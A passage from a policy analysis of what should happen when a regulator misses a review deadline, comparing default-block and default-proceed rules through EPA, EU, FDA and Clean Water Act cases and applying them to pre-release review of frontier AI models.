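EPA officials told GAO that they did not consider these reviews late. EPA's regulations let a company "voluntarily" suspend the 90 days for a set time, and EPA obtained suspensions in almost every case. When the agency searched its data from June 2016 to July 2022 for reviews that had run over without a suspension, it found 22, which it said were most likely due to data-entry errors.

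Congress also lets EPA extend a review by up to 90 days in total for good cause, but the agency must publish its reasons, and a company can challenge them in court. EPA evidently preferred to ask companies for more time. It told GAO that it had used its extension power once since 2016, because of the government shutdown that ended in early 2019.

A chemical maker has little reason to refuse a suspension of EPA's review period. Under default-block, refusing doesn't let it start production on day 91, and may lead EPA to make an unfavourable finding. Unlike companies selling shares, which can reinstate a deadline they have waived, a chemical maker never had a deadline that gave it a right to proceed.

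This makes the official record of a default-block system hard to trust. If an agency reviewing AI models could ask developers for extensions, it might report that it had met every deadline even when models had waited a year. The statute would need to require the agency to publish the total time from submission to decision, including every pause.

### Conditions were the usual result

Between June 2016 and May 2022, EPA completed about 1,200 reviews of premanufacture notices under the 2016 law and prohibited none of the chemicals outright. In 13 cases it required more information before production could begin. It allowed 655, more than half, with restrictions, and the rest without any. Companies also withdrew 380 notices of various kinds during review, and some of those companies may have expected a refusal.

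Default-block gives a reviewer bargaining power. A company that cannot start without EPA's decision will accept limits on how it makes or uses a chemical. Under the 1976 law, EPA had to justify and impose such limits within the 90 days, or the company could start without them. An AI reviewer whose approval was required for release could ask for stronger misuse filters or a staged release, and developers would usually agree. It could also ask for things that have little to do with the danger Congress had in mind, since developers would be just as reluctant to refuse those.

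Whether the restrictions made people safer is much less certain. Industry representatives told GAO that new chemicals are typically safer than the ones they replace, so a slow review prolongs exposure to the more dangerous product. An environmental health group answered that the law is meant to ensure that chemicals are thoroughly evaluated before they enter commerce, and that EPA should not be judged by its speed. GAO did not count the injuries that the new reviews prevented or that delays caused, and without those numbers nobody can tell which default did more good.

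### Attempts to change the chemical rule again

Congress considered two drafts in 2026 that treat a missed deadline differently. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Discussion Draft of Legislation to Modernize the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026) would require the head of EPA to explain personally, in writing, why the agency missed a deadline. It would also limit voluntary suspensions to 180 days. Under its new-chemicals provisions, a company still could not start production just because EPA was late.

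Bergeson and Schmit (2026), in *House Releases Discussion Draft of Legislation to Modernize TSCA*, read this as requiring a separate statement for each late review. At EPA's recent rate, the agency's head might have to sign hundreds a year, and the statements would quickly become form letters. The requirement would suit frontier AI better. A reviewer with ten models a year could not use volume as an excuse, and a minister or agency head who had to sign a public explanation would probably ask about the review before the deadline.

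The Senate committee's draft, which Bloomberg Law's *Senate Releases Draft Bill Overhauling EPA New Chemicals Program* (2026) reported in February, leaves the lapse rule unclear. It would sort chemicals into faster and slower reviews, with the number of days still blank, and stop EPA from asking for more time to cover its own delays. Freedhoff could not tell from the text whether a chemical could enter commerce if the period ended before EPA had finished, and warned that allowing this would bring back the pre-2016 system.

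Senator Alex Padilla shared the worry that a chemical could win approval because an understaffed EPA had missed a deadline. Bergeson & Campbell disagreed, seeing no route to market after a missed deadline except through the draft's "stewardship pathway", which offers quicker access for limited uses. A former head of the programme and a specialist law firm therefore disagreed about the draft's most important consequence. One sentence stating what happens the day after the deadline would have prevented the dispute.

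Neither draft looks likely to pass soon. In August, more than 30 scientists and health advocates urged the Senate not to weaken the Act (SEJ, *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk*, 2026). The drafts had some momentum because EPA's power to charge fees under the Act was about to expire, but a stopgap funding law extended that power in September (Bergeson, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*, 2026). After the midterm elections, Aidala thought Congress might still renew the fees before the end of the session but would probably leave the substance of the Act alone (*The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, 2026). Democrats, who raised most of the objections to the drafts, will control both chambers from January.

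Meanwhile, Freedhoff testified in March that about a quarter of EPA's staff had left within a year, and that the part of the chemicals office that runs the Act had lost about 40 of roughly 360 people. Under default-block, such losses hurt the companies waiting for a decision, whereas under the old rule they would have hurt the public, because more chemicals would have passed without a proper review.

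### How European silence laws sort their exceptions

European legislators have had to decide what an authority's silence means for whole categories of permits at once. ACA-Europe's *The judge and inert administration. Administrative discretionary power* (2023), a questionnaire for an association of Europe's highest administrative courts, distinguishes two models. Silence counts as a refusal in the negative model and as a grant in the positive one, and most legal systems use both.

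Under the European Union's 2006 Services Directive, if a business needs a permit to provide a service and the authority does not respond within its time limit, the permit counts as granted unless different arrangements are in place. Two sets of exceptions narrow this rule considerably.

First, the directive leaves out twelve kinds of service altogether:

- Finance, electronic communications, transport and broadcasting, which mostly have regulatory systems of their own.
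- Healthcare, social services, private security, gambling and temporary work agencies, where a bad provider can do serious harm to customers or workers.
- Non-economic public services, notaries and bailiffs, and other activities that involve official authority.

Second, a country can choose a different rule for any remaining service if an overriding public interest justifies it. The directive's list includes public security, public safety, public health and the environment, and countries can also choose a different rule to protect the legitimate interests of third parties. This exception evidently reflects a view that silence is a poor basis for permits when someone other than the applicant could get hurt.

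France went further in November 2013 by making official silence generally mean consent, where it had previously meant refusal. If an authority does not answer an application within two months, the applicant has permission. The statute itself lists five exceptions. Three are administrative: requests that do not seek an individual decision, requests outside any established procedure, including complaints and appeals, and disputes between the state and its own staff. The fourth covers most requests for money. The fifth covers cases where silent consent would conflict with France's international and European commitments, national security, public order, or constitutional principles and freedoms.

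The government can add further exceptions by decree, and it has added many. When the rule took effect for central government in 2014, officials listed about 1,200 procedures that followed it, but the exceptions outnumbered them. Permits for hazardous industrial plants are among the exceptions, so silence on an application for one still counts as a refusal.

A frontier model review would probably fall among the exceptions in both systems, since its purpose is to protect public safety and national security. These exceptions are evidence of what legislators are willing to risk, and they deserve some weight because legislators made that choice across hundreds of procedures. They are weaker evidence of which rule works better, because officials also like exceptions that free them from a deadline.

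### Why the EU court rejected silent permits

The legal background to France's exception for European commitments is *Commission v Belgium* (2001), case C-230/00, in which the European Commission challenged Belgian rules on environmental permits before the Court of Justice of the European Communities. Under the rules of Flanders and Wallonia, if the first authority did not decide in time, its silence counted as a refusal. The applicant could then go to a second authority, whose silence past the deadline counted as a grant.

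The Flemish government defended the system in its reply to the Commission, before the case reached the court. It said that few permits arose this way and that officials examined each request thoroughly because every authority knew the consequence of missing the deadline. Hammer provisions rely on the same incentive, and it may well have worked in most cases.

The court held that silent permits were incompatible with all five directives, which concerned waste, water pollution, groundwater, industrial air pollution and environmental impact assessment. Four of them required authorisation before an activity began, and the fifth required an assessment before consent. The judges concluded that national authorities must "examine individually every request for authorisation". A silent permit can arise without that examination, so the system would have breached the directives even if Flemish officials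 had examined every request in practice. Belgium did not contest the breach, but in July 2003 the Commission was still pressing it to comply, according to Agence Europe (2003).

The judgment interprets particular directives, so European countries can still use silent consent in areas those directives don't cover, and it has no force in the United States. Its reasoning is still useful to an American drafter, who has to decide the law's purpose before choosing the default. If an AI statute is meant to ensure that someone competent tests each model before release, a default-proceed rule lets a model through without that test. If the statute is meant only to give the government notice and a chance to object, as with American mergers, treating silence as consent is consistent with that purpose.

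A default-block rule can also give the applicant a way to challenge the delay. British planning law treats an authority's silence as a refusal so that the applicant can appeal without first obtaining any further document. In England the appeal goes to the Secretary of State, the responsible minister, who decides the application in the authority's place, as the British answers to ACA-Europe explain. Barr, by contrast, could only ask a court to tell the FDA to hurry up.

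An AI statute could copy this by sending an overdue model to a second official while the hold stays in force. That official would need access to people who can test a model, and they should not be the overworked staff who missed the first deadline.

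## Weighing a wrongful release against a needless delay

A reviewer who runs out of time risks two kinds of error. A wrongful release lets a dangerous model out, and a needless delay holds back a safe one. Drug regulators face the same risks. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, points out that a strict FDA deprives patients of helpful treatments, while a lax one lets unsafe or useless drugs onto the market. No rule for missed deadlines avoids both errors. Releasing models by default produces more wrongful releases, and holding them by default produces more needless delays, so the choice depends on how likely each error is and how much damage it does.

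### A break-even test

Suppose the deadline for reviewing a model has passed without a decision. Six quantities determine which default does less damage:

- p is the chance that a model still unreviewed at the deadline is seriously dangerous.
- q is the chance that more review time would reveal the danger, if there is one.
- r is the share of the harm that the government could still prevent by withdrawing the model after release.
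- H is the harm, in dollars, that a dangerous model would do if nobody withdrew it.
- D is the cost to society of one day's delay.
- T is the number of days by which the reviewer can expect to be late.

Blocking is the better default when

p × q × (1 − r) × H > D × T

The left side is the expected harm that blocking prevents, and the right side is the expected cost of waiting.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that p = 2%, q = 50%, r = 30%, D = $5 million and T = 20 days. Out of 1,000 overdue models, 20 would be dangerous, and extra review time would expose ten of them. The other ten would be released under either rule, so they don't affect the choice. If the first ten had been released at the deadline, withdrawal would have prevented 30% of their harm, so blocking prevents the remaining 70%, or 7 × H in total. Holding 1,000 models for 20 days at $5 million a day each costs $100 billion.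 The harm prevented equals the cost of delay when H is about $14.3 billion. If a dangerous model would do more harm than that, default-block is better.

For open weights, r is zero, and the break-even harm falls to $10 billion.

Some of the harm might be deaths, which a drafter can compare with delay only by putting a price on a life. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, use $885,000, a low figure from a federal payout programme, and note that other estimates exceed $10 million. $14.3 billion corresponds to about 1,400 deaths at $10 million a life and about 16,000 at $885,000. The choice of price affects the result far more than whether the model's weights are open.

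H is also an average, so rare disasters can dominate it. Suppose nine in ten dangerous models would each do $1 billion of damage and the tenth would do $150 billion. The average is then $15.9 billion, which is above the break-even point, even though the typical dangerous model is far below it. A reviewer who considered only the typical case would choose the wrong default.

### Which inputs change the answer

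The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their illustrative values, which give a break-even harm of $14.3 billion.

| Input | Low value | Break-even harm | High value | Break-even harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p, chance of serious danger | 0.2% | $143 billion | 10% | $2.9 billion |
| q, chance that more time reveals it | 10% | $71 billion | 90% | $7.9 billion |
| r, share of harm withdrawal prevents | 0% | $10 billion | 90% | $100 billion |
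| D, cost of a day's delay | $1 million | $2.9 billion | $25 million | $71 billion |
| T, days late | 5 | $3.6 billion | 90 | $64 billion |

Doubling p or q halves the break-even harm, and doubling D or T doubles it. Because all four have equally strong effects, the one that matters most is the one people know least about, which is probably p. Reasonable people could disagree about p by a factor of 50, as in the table, or by more. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) builds this disagreement into its theory, in which developers and regulators expect different levels of risk and the regulator cannot observe what a developer really expects. The developer may well know the most about p, but it also has the strongest motive to report a low number.

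The evidence on T is better, at least from other fields. If an AI office had EPA's recent record on chemicals, it would be at least three months late on most models, and the harm needed to justify blocking would be more than four times as high as in the illustration.

r has little effect until withdrawal is nearly complete. Raising r from zero to 30% adds only $4.3 billion to the break-even figure, while raising it to 90% multiplies the figure by ten. A vague power to order a model off the market therefore does little to justify default-proceed.

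D, the loss to society from a needless delay, is easy to overstate because developers will measure it by their own lost revenue. If a customer spends 20 days using last year's model or a competitor's, society loses only the difference in usefulness between that model and the delayed one. That difference could still be large if the delayed model finds security flaws before criminals do.

The inputs also depend on one another. A reviewer who is later has had more time to look, so q should rise with T, but it rises more and more slowly. Carpenter and Grimmer (2009), in *The Downside of Deadlines*, give a formula for how a reviewer's uncertainty about a product's quality shrinks as evidence comes in:

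V(t) = 1 / (1/s + t/σ²)

Here V(t) is the remaining uncertainty after t days, s is the uncertainty at the start, and σ² measures how noisy the evidence is. With s = 1 and σ² = 30, half the uncertainty remains on day 30. Twenty more days reduce it from 0.50 to about 0.38, and the next twenty only to 0.30, though the added delay does as much harm. So even a drafter who favours default-block has a reason to limit how long the block can last.

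### Whether lateness is a warning sign

A review might run late because the model is troubling. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 submitted models are dangerous, and the reviewer is late on 16 of those 20 but on only 196 of the 980 safe ones. Then 16 of the 212 overdue models are dangerous, so p is 7.5% rather than 2%. With the other inputs unchanged, the break-even harm falls to about $3.8 billion.

But if the reviewer is late because it has too few staff, dangerous and safe models are equally likely to be overdue, and p stays at 2%. This seems closer to the record of the FDA's generic drug division and EPA's chemicals programme, where almost every review was late.

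The default also affects what can be inferred from a reviewer's silence. If the release proceeds by default, a reviewer who had found something alarming would normally object before the deadline, so silence is mildly reassuring, provided the reviewer was working on the file. If the release is blocked by default, the same reviewer could put off an awkward decision indefinitely, and doubtful cases would pile up. Outsiders usually can't tell why a reviewer was silent, which was also a problem under the old chemicals law. A statute could help by requiring the reviewer to publish, on the day of the deadline, which tests it had finished.

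### Whether rivals would do the same harm anyway

H should include only the harm that the model adds. If criminals could do 80% of the damage with a competitor's public model, blocking this one prevents only the other 20%. H then falls from $50 billion to $10 billion, which is below the illustrative break-even point, so the drafter would release the model.

Developers will often make this argument, but it is weaker than it looks because rivals' models also reduce the cost of delay. If a competitor's product can do 80% of the damage, it can probably do much of the useful work too. If D also falls by 80%, to $1 million a day, the break-even harm drops to $2.9 billion and blocking is again the better choice. Rivals' models change the answer only when they can replace the model's dangers and its benefits to different degrees.

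The first developer to reach a dangerous capability can't argue that a comparable model is already available. Once its model is out, every later applicant can, so a wrongful first release weakens the case for holding later models. This suggests a stricter rule for missed deadlines when a model exceeds anything on the market than when it matches existing models. It also matters whether a rival developer is subject to the same law, because the reviewer can hold both models if it is, but can't hold the model of a foreign rival that publishes its weights.

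### What people learn only after release

The break-even test leaves out one benefit of release, which is that people learn about a product by using it. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) analyses this in a two-period model. Information about an activity's effect on other people arrives only after the activity starts, when undoing it is costly. The regulator has to choose how much to decide beforehand and how much to leave for later, and may do best by promising not to reopen the question.

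Early release has some value as a test when a developer hosts its own model, because it can still act on what it learns from the release. With open weights, those lessons come too late to help with that model, though they may still improve the review of the next one.

In *Regulation with Experimentation* (2022), the economists Loseto, Henry and Ottaviani compare three ways of controlling a firm that experiments with a new product: making it pay for damage, ordering it to withdraw the product, and requiring authorisation first. They conclude that authorisation should be lenient wherever a government uses it. This concerns the standard of proof and doesn't settle the lapse rule, because a statute can set a modest standard for evidence of safety and still require someone to review that evidence before release. A modest standard would also be quicker to apply, which reduces T and therefore the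 harm from default-block.

Guerreiro and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI. They show that a tax equal to the expected harm would not produce the best outcome, because developers and regulators disagree about the risk. They propose instead that the regulator first choose between immediate release and a restricted trial, called a sandbox. After a trial, the regulator would use its results to decide whether to allow public release or withdraw the system. In their theory, this approach achieves the best outcome for society.

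However, their regulator always makes the second decision, while a lapse rule covers cases where it doesn't. A drafter could still use a sandbox, letting a few vetted customers have an overdue model while public release stays blocked. If that cut the cost of delay from $5 million to $2 million a day and raised q from 50% to 70%, the harm needed to justify the remaining block would fall from $14.3 billion to about $4.1 billion. Both changes are guesses, and the trial could itself cause some harm. But restricted access plausibly improves both inputs at once, which a simple choice between release and hold cannot do.

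### How each default changes the reviewer's behaviour

So far T has been fixed, which assumes that a reviewer would be equally late under any rule. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, treats approval as a decision about when to stop waiting, made by a regulator who learns over time and faces changing political pressure. Under default-block, the reviewer gains information by waiting, while developers and users bear most of the burden of the delay. The reviewer will therefore tend to wait longer than is good for everyone else, even if it is neither lazy nor hostile to the industry.

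Under a default-proceed rule, a reviewer who misses the deadline can no longer stop the release beforehand, so a reviewer running out of time may hurry or refuse. Refusing is often safer for the reviewer. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) observe in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* that when the FDA rejects a drug before a deadline, it often just sends the work back to the company, and it risks much less of its reputation than it would by approving the drug. A default-proceed statute for AI might therefore lead to many last-minute refusals and resubmissions, causing the delay its drafter hoped to avoid.

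Carpenter and Grimmer model a reviewer who receives a steady flow of evidence about a product's quality, along with occasional adverse events such as a patient's liver failing. Each day the reviewer either approves the product or waits for more evidence, and earns a bonus for approving it by the deadline. The deadline shortens the average review. But the larger the bonus, the more products the reviewer wrongly approves, and the error rate can climb exponentially. Under many plausible assumptions, the timing of decisions also becomes less predictable. They assume that approval is hard to reverse, which fits open weights well. But their reviewer can't refuse a product, so the model probably overstates how many wrongful approvals a nervous reviewer of AI models would make.

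Because of these reactions, comparing the defaults for a single overdue model is not enough. Suppose that under default-block, 60 of every 100 reviews would run an average of 20 days late, at a total cost of $6 billion. Congress then switches to default-proceed, and the reviewer speeds up. Ten of those 60 models are released unreviewed, and the other 50 get a hurried review that misses half the dangers a full one would have caught. With the earlier values of p, q and r, the unreviewed releases cause expected harm of 0.07 × H and the hurried clearances cause 0.175 × H, for a total of 0.245 × H. The break-even harm rises from $14.3 billion to about $24.5 billion because the switch leads the reviewer to do at least part of the work on most of these models.

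More than two thirds of the harm in this example comes from reviews that met the deadline. Official statistics would show ten missed deadlines and 50 timely decisions, making the new rule look safer than it was.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The best evidence on hurried reviews comes from the FDA. In 1992 Congress let the agency collect fees from drug companies, and in return the FDA agreed to decide at least 90% of applications on time. The deadline was six months for priority drugs and 12 months, later reduced to ten, for others. If the FDA missed these targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees. The system was still default-block, so a drug whose review ran late could not be sold until the FDA approved it.

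The FDA's average drug review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. In March 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported a possible drawback in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They compared drugs approved shortly before a deadline with drugs approved at other times, checking which were later withdrawn for safety reasons or given a black-box warning, the most prominent warning on an American drug label. Of the drugs approved near a deadline, 14% had such problems, compared with 3% of the others.

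The FDA said it could not reproduce these numbers. One of its officials, Douglas Throckmorton, added that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, as Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported. Carpenter rechecked the data and published a correction that July. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, from 1993 to 2005, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline had serious problems, compared with 5% of 226 others. Carpenter admitted that his team had overlooked four or five black-box warnings, and said that the FDA's own records were missing many too.

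The corrected percentages work out to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. With numbers this small, a few overlooked warnings can change the result a lot, which helps explain why the two sides argued so hard over individual drugs. They also seem to have disagreed about what counted as near a deadline, since 88 of 314 drugs is far from a vast majority.

The 2012 study by Carpenter and colleagues used more data. They first examined 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008 to check whether the deadlines had changed when drugs were approved. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still awaiting approval was about eight times as likely to get it in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the rate had dropped nearly twelvefold. Drugs submitted before 1992 had shown no such peak.

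They then looked at safety in 337 drugs approved after the deadlines took effect, adjusting for the disease, the drug's novelty and priority status, and the company's experience with the FDA. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal, compared with drugs approved at other times. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that this may be because staff had too little time late in a hurried review to settle the label warnings and risk-management plan.

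FDA economists disputed this study as well. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli identified errors in its data and argued that it left out obvious alternative explanations. When they corrected the data and added more controls, the link was no longer statistically significant. In 2017, Schick, Nardinelli and three co-authors examined more than 200 drugs, of which 11 had left the market for safety reasons and 30 had received new boxed warnings. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug and device regulation, reported that closeness to the deadline did not predict either outcome. The team concluded that reviewers may be unable to detect these problems before a drug goes on sale.

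Cohen and colleagues looked instead at dates with no legal significance. Across the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea, regulators issued 18.6% of their drug approvals in December, more than twice an even monthly share. Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported adverse effects in the United States and Europe than comparable drugs approved in other months. American approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving, but approvals elsewhere did not.

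The most obvious objection to Carpenter's work is that difficult drugs take longer to review and so reach the deadline more often. The study of December approvals helps answer it, because drugs approved in December were no more novel than others, and drugs that companies had submitted at the right time for a December decision were no more dangerous. The study has its own weakness, since reports of adverse effects depend partly on how many people take a drug, and the researchers could adjust for American sales but not European ones. Their rough estimate of 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year from rushed reviews also leaves out any patients whom earlier approval saved.

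The studies leave little doubt that deadlines affect when regulators decide, and rushed decisions are probably also worse. If Carpenter is right, a default-proceed rule for AI models would cause harm through the hurried reviews it encourages. If the FDA economists are right, haste does little damage because extra time reveals little, which means q is low and default-block prevents little harm. But q is probably higher for AI models than for drugs, since a rare side effect may appear only after thousands of people have taken a drug. Reviewers can test directly whether a model will help someone break into a computer network, although they will still miss uses that nobody thought to try.

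### Making a reviewer punctual without releasing the model

The FDA's fee system shows that Congress can put pressure on a reviewer without allowing a product onto the market just because the reviewer hasn't decided. The pressure was financial, and some of the money paid for more reviewers. An AI statute could likewise tie part of the office's budget to the share of reviews it finishes on time. This would reduce T, though it would also recreate some of the temptation to rush.

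A single deadline can also leave the reviewer with less reason to finish a review that is already late. Once the FDA had missed a deadline, a late approval no longer counted towards the yearly target, and the rate of approvals fell. Carpenter and colleagues had predicted this, because staff then had more reason to work on applications they could still decide on time. A second deadline two weeks after the first, with a heavier consequence for the reviewer, would give it a reason to return to the overdue model.

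Wu proposes rewarding agencies for meeting deadlines instead of penalizing them for delay. Courts would review a regulation less strictly, or not at all, if the agency issued it on time. Wu thinks this would work best where speed matters and the agency is short of resources, and might never be suitable where the agency's aims conflict with those of Congress. For a model review, the same reward would weaken the developer's protection against a hasty refusal, so offering it only for clearances would be safer.

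To address rushed decisions, Cohen and colleagues suggest putting drugs approved in a busy period into a "holding tank" for one more check before sale. For hosted models, a statute could allow release and require the second check within a few weeks, so that the reviewer would look again at a model cleared on day 29. For open weights, the second check would have to come before publication.

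## Deciding when the clock starts, stops and counts as met

A 30-day review can last a month or a year, depending on which days count. Under default-proceed, a reviewer who controls the count can postpone the deadline indefinitely, and a developer who controls it can use up the reviewer's time before testing begins. Under default-block, the model stays on hold even after the deadline passes, but the count still affects when the developer can appeal and whether the reviewer appears to meet its deadlines.

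Much of the American case law on such clocks comes from section 401 of the Clean Water Act. A company seeking a federal licence for a dam or pipeline that may discharge into a river must first ask the state to certify that the project meets water quality standards. If the state "fails or refuses to act" within a reasonable time, which can be no more than a year after it receives the request, it can no longer block the project by denying certification. The missed deadline doesn't approve the project, because the company still needs the federal licence, usually from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC).

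### Starting on receipt or on completeness

In November 2015 New York's environment department received a request from Millennium, a company planning a 7.8-mile gas pipeline. Two weeks later the department called the request incomplete, and in June 2016 it asked for more information. Millennium answered in August. The department then said it had until at least 30 August 2017 to decide. It denied the request on that day, 21 months after receiving it.

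In *New York State Department of Environmental Conservation v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2018), the Second Circuit held that the state's refusal came too late because the statute starts the one-year clock when the state receives a request. If the clock started only once the state found the request complete, the state could keep asking for information indefinitely, much as Kelsey did with thalidomide.

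If the clock starts when the state receives a request, an applicant can file a nearly empty form and wait for the deadline to pass. The Second Circuit answered that a state can deny an incomplete request "without prejudice", which leaves the applicant free to apply again. That protects the state but also gives it another way to gain time, because the new application starts a new one-year clock.

A fixed list of contents limits both tactics. EPA's January proposal, *Updating the Water Quality Certification Regulations* (2026), separates the information a state needs to begin from the information it needs to decide. The starting list includes the federal application, a description and map of the discharges, and relevant material the applicant already has or can easily get. If an item is missing, the year does not start. The state may ask for more later, but the clock keeps running. Earlier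 rules had let states add their own items, and companies complained that they could not tell when the period began. EPA (2026) announced the final rule, with one checklist for every request, on 2 December. It takes effect on 2 February 2027, according to ECOticias' *Some states and Tribes opposed it* (2026).

A list for frontier models could have three items:

- Working access to the exact version the developer plans to release, with enough capacity for the reviewer's tests.
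- A version with its safeguards switched off, so that reviewers can measure what the model would do for someone who got round them.
- Documents the developer already has, including its own safety tests, a description of the safeguards, and whether it will host the model or publish the weights.

Reviewers could check all three within a day or two. The list should not include "an adequate safety evaluation", because judging whether the evaluation is adequate is the purpose of the review.

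The second item needs careful wording. A developer can turn off a filter that sits outside the model, but training a model to refuse requests changes its parameters, so the developer may have to supply a separate version without that training. The developer could hand over a less capable version, and reviewers could check for this by giving both versions ordinary tasks, such as writing software. If the version without safeguards does much worse, they may be testing the wrong model.

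Someone also has to certify that the submission is complete. A reviewer could delay the start by withholding certification, while a developer could certify that a broken login counts as "access". A reasonable compromise is for the developer to sign the checklist and the filing system to issue a time-stamped receipt. The reviewer would then have three working days to list every missing item in a single notice. The clock would run from the receipt unless the reviewer correctly identifies something missing, in which case it would run from the day the missing material arrives.

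If the reviewer sends a second notice about something that was already missing from the first submission, that would be a sign of stalling. If a developer throttles the reviewer's account, that would show up in access logs. The statute could extend the review by one day for each day access fails, so that the developer wouldn't benefit from an outage and nobody would have to prove it was deliberate.

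### Questions that stop the clock

Reviewers will have questions that no checklist covers. Some laws allow tolling, which means pausing the clock. Under section 401, by contrast, a state's questions do not pause the one-year clock.

Both approaches invite abuse. If every question stops the clock, a reviewer who is running late can send one just before the deadline. If no question stops it, a developer under default-proceed can answer slowly until time runs out. Under default-block, the reviewer has little need to stop the clock, but it may still want to do so to make its record of meeting deadlines look better, as EPA did in its chemical reviews.

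One compromise is to stop the clock only while an answer is late. Suppose a review is meant to take 30 days, the developer has three days to answer each question, and the reviewer sends questions on days 5, 12 and 20. If each answer takes five days, stopping the clock for the whole wait adds 15 days, so the review lasts 45. Stopping it only for the late days adds two days per question, so the review lasts 36. A developer that always answers within three days gets its decision on day 30.

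This rule encourages reviewers to ask early, since a question on day 29 gains them nothing. But a late test may reveal something alarming that only the developer can explain. The statute could allow one extension of perhaps ten days for this, if a named official signs a public statement of what the test found and what the reviewer still needs to know. If officials signed extensions on day 29 for most models, that would suggest the office was using them to cover a backlog.

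Predictable steps should not stop the clock. The EPA proposal would end automatic extensions for a state's public notice procedures, because the state knows about them in advance and can allow for them when it agrees on a timetable. If every model review needs security clearances for the testers or a meeting of an advisory panel, the deadline should include that time. Government shutdowns are harder to plan for and need a separate rule.

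### Withdrawing and resubmitting

An applicant can also withdraw its request just before the deadline and file it again. The best-known example is the D.C. Circuit's *Hoopa Valley Tribe v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2019). PacifiCorp's licence for a series of dams on the Klamath River expired in 2006, but the company could keep running them on annual interim licences even though they did not meet modern environmental standards. In a 2010 settlement with California, Oregon and other parties on removing some of the dams, PacifiCorp agreed to withdraw and refile its certification requests as often as necessary to stop the states' review time from running out.

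Each year PacifiCorp sent a one-page letter that withdrew and resubmitted the same request. More than a decade after the first filing, neither state had decided. FERC accepted this because it treated each letter as a new request that restarted the one-year deadline. The court held that the letters "were not new requests at all" and that both states had lost their power over the licence. Such delays were widespread. Of the 43 licence applications before FERC, 27 were waiting for a state's certification, four of them for more than ten years.

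PacifiCorp and the states had made the arrangement together, so neither had any reason to complain about it. The Hoopa Valley Tribe, whose reservation lies downstream and which had not signed the settlement, brought the challenge. A statute that lets only the applicant enforce the deadline would leave this kind of collusion unchallenged.

Later courts have read the decision narrowly. In *Village of Morrisville, Vermont v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (Edwards, 2025), a village twice withdrew and refiled its request for a hydroelectric project while it negotiated for easier conditions. When Vermont imposed conditions the village disliked, the village argued that the state had run out of time. The court rejected this argument as gamesmanship because the village had sought the delay for its own benefit.

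Collusion is also hard to prove. In another 2025 case, a California irrigation district pointed to letters in which the state acknowledged each refiling and noted the new deadline. The D.C. Circuit (2025) upheld FERC's view that the evidence did not show a coordinated scheme. According to the law firm Troutman, no court since *Hoopa Valley* had found enough evidence of one. Judges may be cautious because a state found to have colluded loses its say over a dam whose licence can last 50 years.

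EPA's final rule bars states from asking applicants to withdraw and resubmit. This helps, but a reviewer can still prompt a withdrawal by mentioning that it is leaning towards refusal. A frontier developer would often prefer a quiet withdrawal to a public finding that its model is dangerous.

It would be simpler to make withdrawing and refiling useless as a way to restart the clock than to investigate motives. The statute could count the days already used towards any later submission of the same model, while giving the reviewer at least ten days after refiling. A developer that withdrew on day 29 and refiled the next week would then face ten more days instead of 30. The minimum should apply only once, because otherwise the parties could keep refiling to extend the review ten days at a time.

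Reviewers and developers could also agree on a false starting date. New York once asked an applicant to accept a later date of receipt, and FERC found that the state had lost its power to rule on the application. Edwards notes that the Second Circuit upheld that finding. The time-stamped receipt prevents this problem if the statute forbids the parties from agreeing to change the date.

A developer waiting to release a new model usually loses from delay, but the owner of an old dam may gain from a slow license renewal, because it can keep operating under the old conditions. A law that made developers renew their permission for models already on sale would give them the same incentive to delay. Permission to keep selling during a renewal review should therefore end on a fixed date.

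### A new checkpoint on day 25

Suppose the developer who submitted a model on 1 March sends a new checkpoint (a later saved version of the model) on 26 March, with five of the 30 days left. *Hoopa Valley* does not settle what should happen, because PacifiCorp's requests were identical and the court expressly declined to decide how different a request must be to count as new.

| Effect of the change | Decision due | How the developer could exploit it | How the reviewer could exploit it |
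|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 March | Submit a harmless version first and swap in the real one at the end | Refuse the new version because too little time remains |
| The full 30 days restart | 25 April | Leave a known weakness in place to avoid the wait | Suggest a small repair near each deadline |
| At least ten days must remain | 5 April | Present a major upgrade as a repair | Ask for another repair every ten days |

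The first rule is the most dangerous under default-proceed because the reviewer might spend 25 days testing a model that the developer never meant to release. Restarting the full 30 days has the same drawback as the securities rule on amendments.

A better rule would tie any permission to one exact version of the model. Software can calculate a short fingerprint, called a cryptographic hash, from a model's parameters, and in practice any change to the parameters produces a different hash. The version from 1 March would keep its deadline of 31 March, and if the reviewer missed it, only that version could be released. If that version had a serious weakness, the reviewer would have to refuse it by 31 March. The new checkpoint would have its own deadline, ten days away for a repair and 30 for an upgrade.

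The reviewer could tell repairs from upgrades by running the same tests of dangerous abilities on both checkpoints. If the new one scores higher by more than a published margin, it counts as an upgrade. Such tests can miss an ability nobody thought to measure, so further training above a set amount of computing power should count as an upgrade too. The reviewer should measure both the change in scores and the added training from the version first submitted. Otherwise a developer could reach a much stronger model through a series of small "repairs", each just under the margin.

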